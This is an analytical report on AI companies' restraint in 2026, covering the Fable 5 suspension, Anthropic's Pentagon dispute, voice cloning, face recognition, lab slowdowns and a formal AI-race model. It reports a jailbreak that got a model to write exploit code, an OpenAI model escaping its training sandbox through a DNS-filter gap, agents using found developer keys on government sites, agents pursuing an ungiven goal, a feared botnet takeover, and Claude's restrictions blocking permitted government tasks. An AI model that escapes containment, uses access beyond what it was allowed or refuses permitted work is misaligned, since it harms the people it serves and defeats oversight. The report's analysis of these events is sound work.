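Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using it or Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

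Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the technique gave attackers no capability they couldn't get from other models.

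Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process. However, Anthropic had spent two months telling officials and the public how dangerous this class of model was, which weakened its objection to the government acting on those warnings.

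Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that officials had approved, and Wingrove and Metz reported on 27 June that OpenAI had agreed. As a result, neither company was offering its newest model to the general public in the last days of June. Anthropic's decision to hold back on its own in April had not produced this result, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later.

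## Limits on military use, voice cloning and face recognition

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public for nine weeks, but companies have kept some limits on customers and uses for years, even while rivals sold what they refused to sell. Such limits should be easier to keep than limits on training because they do not slow a company's research. Google nevertheless abandoned its best-known limit, a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic kept two limits on military use even when the American government threatened its business.

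### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage and identify targets. Thousands of employees protested and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles, in which it promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies mainly meant to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted in Newsio's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025).

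Google removed both promises in February 2025, after nearly seven years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as Fortune (2025) reported. They linked this competition to geopolitics, so they probably had rival countries in mind as well as rival companies. By then, OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had announced that November that they were opening their models to American defence agencies.

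In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Fortune (2026) contrasted their failure with the success of the 2018 protest. The protesters had less leverage than in 2018 because OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI already had classified agreements (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026) and Google no longer had a published pledge for them to cite.

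Google still exercised some of its old caution in private. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. Google didn't announce the withdrawal, which became public only when Bloomberg reported it two months later.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for purposes it forbade to other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of two lawsuits over the dispute, sets out this history.

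In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that AI could turn records the government may legally buy, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower, that today's models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable, so Anthropic could drop this limit later without contradicting itself.

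On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The pressure came from a customer, but the customer could credibly threaten to replace Anthropic because Anthropic had competitors.

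Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day.

### The government's argument

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the two sides mainly disagreed about who should decide how the military may use a tool it has bought.

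Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, set out the security case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that its terms would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law required. He also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

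Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) defended the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to switch, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. The California court found that once the military had deployed a model, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, or see what users asked it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael was still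 sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that the designation under the first law was baseless. She also ruled against Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

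The government told the appeals court in Washington that Lin's ruling did not affect the second designation, which it had made under a different statute (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026)). It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. In one such case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model. Lin had given that case little weight because Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem.

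The second designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in military systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

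If the September ruling stands, any company that insists on a limit the Pentagon finds unacceptable risks a security designation as well as the loss of a contract. Anthropic made this argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes". The three companies' terms differ in wording and in how anyone could enforce them.

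| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only; Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude |
| OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Contract, filters run by OpenAI and OpenAI staff with security clearance |
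| Google, April 2026 | Advisory limit on mass surveillance | Advisory limit on weapons without human oversight | The government can request changes to safety settings |

OpenAI's limit on weapons adds little to existing rules, because it applies only where those rules already require human control. OpenAI says the contract preserves the current rules even if the government later relaxes them. It also says that its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's assurance about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) stressed that outsiders had no proof of the protections. Amodei dismissed the protections as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff, and later apologised for the message's tone.

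But OpenAI had a fair point about enforcement. Anthropic had stricter wording but no way to detect violations, whereas OpenAI says it can check for itself that the military respects its limits. If OpenAI has full control over its filters, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a power to block military work similar to the one the Pentagon didn't want Anthropic to have.

Anthropic's refusal may also have improved OpenAI's contract. Amodei had cited the government's purchase of personal data as his main example of legal but dangerous surveillance. Four days later, amid a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on using such data to monitor Americans. OpenAI said the change was meant to make its principles clearer, and it did not credit Anthropic.

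### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, but the designation and Trump's order threatened far more than the $200 million agreement. The company told the California court that they could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they took full effect. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Amodei (2026) was more reassuring to customers, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. Both statements could be true, because Hegseth's public ban went much further than the Pentagon's letter. Lin blocked the ban and Trump's order within a month, so the worst losses probably never came, and the dispute did not prevent Anthropic's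 record share sale in November.

Anthropic gained some customers. On 28 February Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). 9to5Mac cited a reported 295% rise in people uninstalling ChatGPT, but described Claude's time at the top as brief. The dispute also cannot explain most of Claude's rise in the rankings, which began more than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER, for *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, that Claude had risen from 42nd place on 8 February and had been in the top ten almost every day since.

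There are no figures on whether the refusal helped Anthropic hire or keep staff. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so the refusal evidently won some respect among the people the company competes to recruit.

### Voice cloning

A voice-cloning model copies a person's voice from a short recording and can read out any text in that voice. Meta announced one called Voicebox in June 2023 but kept the model and its code private because of possible misuse. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which needs 15 seconds of speech, and gave a few partners access. That June, Microsoft described VALL-E 2 as the first such system to match human speech on standard tests, and said it had no plans to put the model in a product.

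Start-ups were already selling similar tools. ElevenLabs had opened its service to the public in January 2023, and within days users were making celebrities appear to say offensive things. A year later, a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

None of the three companies kept voice cloning off the market, so these cases don't count as limits that lasted. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was offering custom voices to approved business customers, with much less publicity than it had given withholding Voice Engine. Microsoft was already selling another voice-cloning service when it announced VALL-E 2. In August 2025 it published VibeVoice, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a sample, but removed the code within weeks, after finding that people had misused it. Meta did not release Voicebox, but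 in July 2025 it bought PlayAI, a start-up that sold voice cloning.

OpenAI and Microsoft still approve customers individually and require a recording in which the speaker agrees to have their voice copied. Many start-ups require less. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four, including PlayAI's, had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Competition from those products may have ended the outright refusal to sell, but it has not forced the two larger companies to drop the consent check.

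### Face recognition

Google's decision on face recognition lasted longer. In December 2018 it said that its cloud division would not sell a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through important technology and policy questions. Amazon and Microsoft were already selling such services. At the end of 2025, Google's image-analysis service could still detect faces in pictures but not identify them. Google made one notable exception in 2019, for approved media companies that wanted to find celebrities in their footage.

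With this decision, Google gave up only one product in a large business, and probably not a very profitable one. It still uses face recognition in its own products, for example to group pictures of the same person in Google Photos, and its cloud customers can run other companies' face recognition software on its computers.

Google's competitors also became more cautious. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in June 2020, and Amazon extended its one-year ban on police use indefinitely in 2021. Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, but Google faced less pressure from its main cloud competitors.

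### Why some limits lasted

Low cost explains Google's decision on face recognition and the consent checks on cloned voices fairly well. It also fits the weapons pledge, which Google kept while it had little defence business and dropped as the market for military AI grew. Low cost doesn't explain why Anthropic kept its two limits after the government threatened a large part of its revenue. Amodei says the company also gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though that decision pleased the American government.

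The law probably helped too. In Illinois, people can sue a company that collects data about their faces without consent, for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, and Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million over Google Photos. A company that sells face recognition to anyone who asks takes on part of this risk, so it has a financial reason to be cautious. For Anthropic, legal risk worked against restraint, because the threat came from the government, which was also its customer.

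Clear rules are harder to abandon quietly. Any developer can check whether Google's service identifies people by their faces, and anyone who reads a contract can see whether it contains Anthropic's two exceptions. Google's promise about surveillance was harder to check because it depended on which norms counted as accepted. But a company can still abandon a clear rule openly, as Google did when it deleted its promise on weapons and survived the criticism.

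Anthropic's public identity seems to have mattered more. It told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If it had given in publicly, it might have lost staff and customers as well as self-respect. Yet Anthropic had also built its reputation on its pledge to pause, and it dropped that pledge in the same week.

Keeping a limit when it is easy is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep one when it is hard. For nearly seven years, Google's weapons pledge looked as firm as its decision on face recognition. Anthropic's limits had also been easy to keep, since the Pentagon had accepted them for about two years, and nobody could have known from those years whether the company would keep them under threat.

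Even an expensive limit on how a company's models are used is weak evidence that the company would stop training them. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, OpenAI gained a customer, but Anthropic did not fall behind in research. It might fall behind if it paused training while its competitors continued.

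## The slowdowns OpenAI and Anthropic announced in late 2026

OpenAI stopped training for a few days in September 2026 because a model had escaped from its training environment. Anthropic put off training its next model in November, although it had had no such incident, and Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

In mid-August, OpenAI was slowing its work on Astra, but Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles and noted that both were preparing to go public.

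That month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer while it trained and tested on a smaller scale, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

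### OpenAI's halt in September

The new standards soon proved too weak. On 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the DNS filter, which should have stopped it from looking up outside websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch also failed. The model connected over the internet to another company's chatbot.

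OpenAI announced the halt several days later, hours after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on government websites during the summer. In one case, agents had found developer keys and used them to get public data from the Department of Education. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the two announcements together, but OpenAI's incident report linked the halt to the escape. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) noted that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. OpenAI had therefore ended its first pause with safeguards that failed on 20 September.

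This time OpenAI stopped both training and testing its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, about six days after announcing the halt and 11 days after the escape.

OpenAI used the time to have AI agents look for holes in its defences. After the Hugging Face incident it had closed many of the connections a model might use to reach the internet, but it had kept some services for recording measurements, storing logs and checking identities. The agents got limited internet access through nearly all of these services. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network rules and told its suppliers about the holes, according to a Bloomberg report retold in 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026).

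OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it judges its safeguards good enough. This may be the more demanding restriction, because it has no end date and presumably makes it harder to teach models to use live websites.

The halt was too short to be much of a test of competitive pressure. No rival could gain a meaningful lead in six days, so OpenAI never had to choose between staying stopped and falling behind. OpenAI also took longer to announce the restart than the halt, disclosing it on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

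### Amodei's September essay

That same month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents pursued a goal nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

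He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the faults researchers would need to study. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps, but committed Anthropic to only the first:

1. Each frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
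2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company kept its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would make a later promise to slow down much easier to check, but they would not slow Anthropic down themselves. Amodei left that to the second and third steps, which Anthropic could not take alone.

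This was close to Anthropic's reasoning in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause because its competitors would carry on. Many of the companies' employees wanted coordination too. In an open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request but pointed out that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to change speed.

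### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic was now slowing part of its own work without waiting for an agreement.

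Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training the next generation. It would use the delay mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a delay only when the company has a significant lead or its competitors are all careful. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy probably did not require Anthropic to wait.

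Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety work. Rojas reported that they came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). This may set the company back more than the delay does, because a training team can prepare for a postponed run while it waits, but it loses the work of people who have moved elsewhere. The loss depends on how large those teams were and how long the employees stay away.

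The third measure is a 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier can help with research on stronger ones. Amodei presented it as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. When Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview in February, it withheld the model from its own staff for only 24 hours while it ran checks.

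Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's 14. If each generation of models takes six months and has to wait for help from the one before, a 14-day wait makes each cycle about 8% longer, while a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it a third to a half longer. The difference matters most if AI begins to produce new generations very quickly. If AI could do all the other work almost instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations a year, and the longer waits would allow only four to six. Anthropic's 14-day wait is therefore a trial of the procedure, and would do little to prevent the runaway progress that Amodei fears. He had a competitive reason to start small, since Anthropic's rivals can use a new model for research the day they finish it.

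The separate pause on the general release of new advanced models now affects only models that Anthropic has already trained, because a model whose pretraining starts in January would not be ready to sell for months.

On 24 November, six days before the essay, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had such models, which were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

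The report is based on what employees told a journalist, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk. It also makes Amodei's explanation look a little narrow. He wrote that the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. That can be true even if Anthropic's newest models had worried their testers, because a model can be hard to control in tests without causing an incident.

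### Whether six weeks is a real sacrifice

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But it is much shorter than the year or two he had hoped for in September, and no outsider has shown that Anthropic can fix serious faults in alignment or security in six weeks. The words "at least" allow for a longer delay.

Anthropic may also have given up less by delaying than it seems. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that using the delay as cover after such a public statement would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. The embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably than a whistleblower,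 if Anthropic lets them see its original training schedule and publish what they find.

A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought Anthropic was making several choices at once that would hurt it competitively, but saw two reasons why it could now risk them. One was that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's two known training halts, the first of them in the summer, add up to about 20 days, and the hold on its largest run may account for more. The other was that both companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to train models on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT, a shortcut called distillation. If this is right, Anthropic held back at a time when its rivals were less able to take advantage.

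One purpose of Anthropic's delay, protecting model weights from theft, also serves its commercial interest. Stolen weights could let criminals or a hostile government use a dangerous model, but they would also give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable product for free. A company that cared only about profit might well delay a training run to prevent that. It would have less reason to move 100 people out of the teams that build its products, so the staff transfer is better evidence of restraint.

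### The worry about China

Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up about a ninth to a quarter of such a lead if the Chinese labs continued at full speed. The lead may be smaller. On 3 December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. His comparison leaves out stronger models that American companies have not released, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict.

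Amodei answers that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has other ways to keep China behind, above all its export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and supported the three bills that Amodei wanted Congress to pass to keep China behind. But if export controls have to preserve the lead while American companies slow down, Anthropic's restraint depends partly on a government that has shown little interest in slowing. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

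### Free to slow down already

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that the companies are already free to slow down. Landymore (2026) made the same point as a joke in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wishing someone could do something about Altman's concern.

The objection is right that no law stops Anthropic from delaying a model for as long as it likes, and Anthropic's own announcement shows that a company can act before an agreement exists. The objection is less convincing about what the companies want, since a company may reasonably prefer that everyone slow down and still not want to be the only one. RogerDearnaley illustrated this with invented odds. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. Anthropic would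 then lower the odds to 60% by stopping alone.

That example assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, which every company is inclined to believe about itself. It also leaves out the options between full speed and stopping, such as keeping up with the others without trying to lead. Mowshowitz similarly argued that Anthropic's race to the top still involves racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pushes others to do the same. He noted that Amodei accepts that a company can encourage good practice from second place.

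### Antitrust law and the September lawsuit

Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to slow down together than alone. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a violation. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

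On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, especially when the companies kept releasing models and disagreed about whether they needed a waiver. But even a failed lawsuit can be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic published their November essays within hours of each other, which a plaintiff could try to present as a signal between competitors.

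The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to decide on any delay separately, without discussing its length with one another. That is probably the least stable way to slow down, because each company has to guess whether the others will follow. Clearer rules might help, even without a full exemption. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

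### Rivals and shareholders

OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay the day it appeared. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and people's own abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described the proposal as one for AI labs to agree on, with safeguards in place before each step up.

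Anthropic had accepted a small disadvantage immediately, while OpenAI was proposing that all the leading developers accept a limit on systems that do not exist yet. Altman and Brockman also defended competition, writing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They had some reason not to offer another delay, since OpenAI had already stopped training twice that year. But it stopped both times after seeing evidence of danger from its own models, which is not equivalent to slowing down before something goes wrong.

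Google, xAI, Meta and the main Chinese labs are not known to have announced matching delays by early December. xAI was still trying to catch up, and on 10 November its head, Elon Musk, predicted that its next major model, Grok 5, would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times. If he is right, xAI will release it in January or February, around the time Anthropic plans to start its postponed training run. Musk's predictions about his own products are unreliable, but a strong Grok 5 would test Anthropic's willingness to wait.

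Anthropic's new shareholders are another source of pressure. The company's shares had traded for only six days before Amodei published the essay, too short a time to know how much the price normally moves, so any rise or fall afterward would be poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The essay also called for mandatory testing and for blocking some models, as Ortutay reported, and investors may have cared more about those proposals than about six weeks. A steady share price could mean that they approved of the caution, or that they thought it too slight to affect sales. A better sign of pressure would be shareholders asking Amodei to shorten the delay after a rival's launch.

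### What would count as holding

Anthropic delayed its training run until January to improve security and alignment. Starting then will not prove much, because Anthropic has already said it will. Evidence that it has met the higher standard would matter more. The clearest sign of restraint would be a second postponement because the work was unfinished, particularly if a competitor had just released a better model.

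| Commitment | Would count as holding | Would count as collapsing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Training starts in January or later, and the embedded evaluators confirm that security and alignment have improved | Training starts early, or starts on time without the improvements because a rival has moved ahead |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The company keeps to it for every new frontier model, or lengthens it towards 60 days | Anthropic makes an exception for an urgent project, or stops describing its new models as advancing the frontier |
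| Anthropic's staff transfer | Most of the 100 or more employees are still doing safety work in the summer of 2027 | They return to their old teams once the training run begins |
| OpenAI's offline training | Internet access returns only after OpenAI publishes tests of the new safeguards | Access returns without such evidence after a competitor's launch |

Outsiders can check few of these measures without help. Anthropic will probably announce when pretraining begins, but only people inside the company can see when a new model first helps with research, or what 100 employees are working on. The embedded evaluators could report on all of Anthropic's measures, but outsiders would find their silence hard to interpret unless Anthropic has promised to let them publish bad news.

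## Why a lab that fears falling behind takes more risk

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading companies are so close together. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a well-known formal model of an AI race in which the size of the lead also determines how careful the leader can be without being overtaken.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e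 stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

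s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with d as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The follower would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake. Overtaking would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as staying behind (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by doing so.

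The follower never wins in either example, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader take a large risk. Halving the enmity also improves the leader's safety exactly as much as doubling its lead would. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Google's and Microsoft's investments in Anthropic may help a little, since each now gains something if Anthropic succeeds. Appendix A of Anthropic's safety policy also ties restraint to a lead, since one of its two duties to delay applies only while the company is well ahead.

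### More teams and better information

To work out the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and if it is small, cutting corners does. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
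|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger because they narrow the gap in capability between the top two. When μ is 1, that gap averages a third with two teams but only a sixth with five. Extra teams can reduce the danger, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team rarely beats several others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

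Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the race to build artificial general intelligence in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed, presumably because they expect a rival getting there first to be worse still. Dividing the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed in the model.

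*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams have information about capabilities. The risk is always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team without that information might already be winning, so cutting safety could spoil its victory for no benefit. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut safety.

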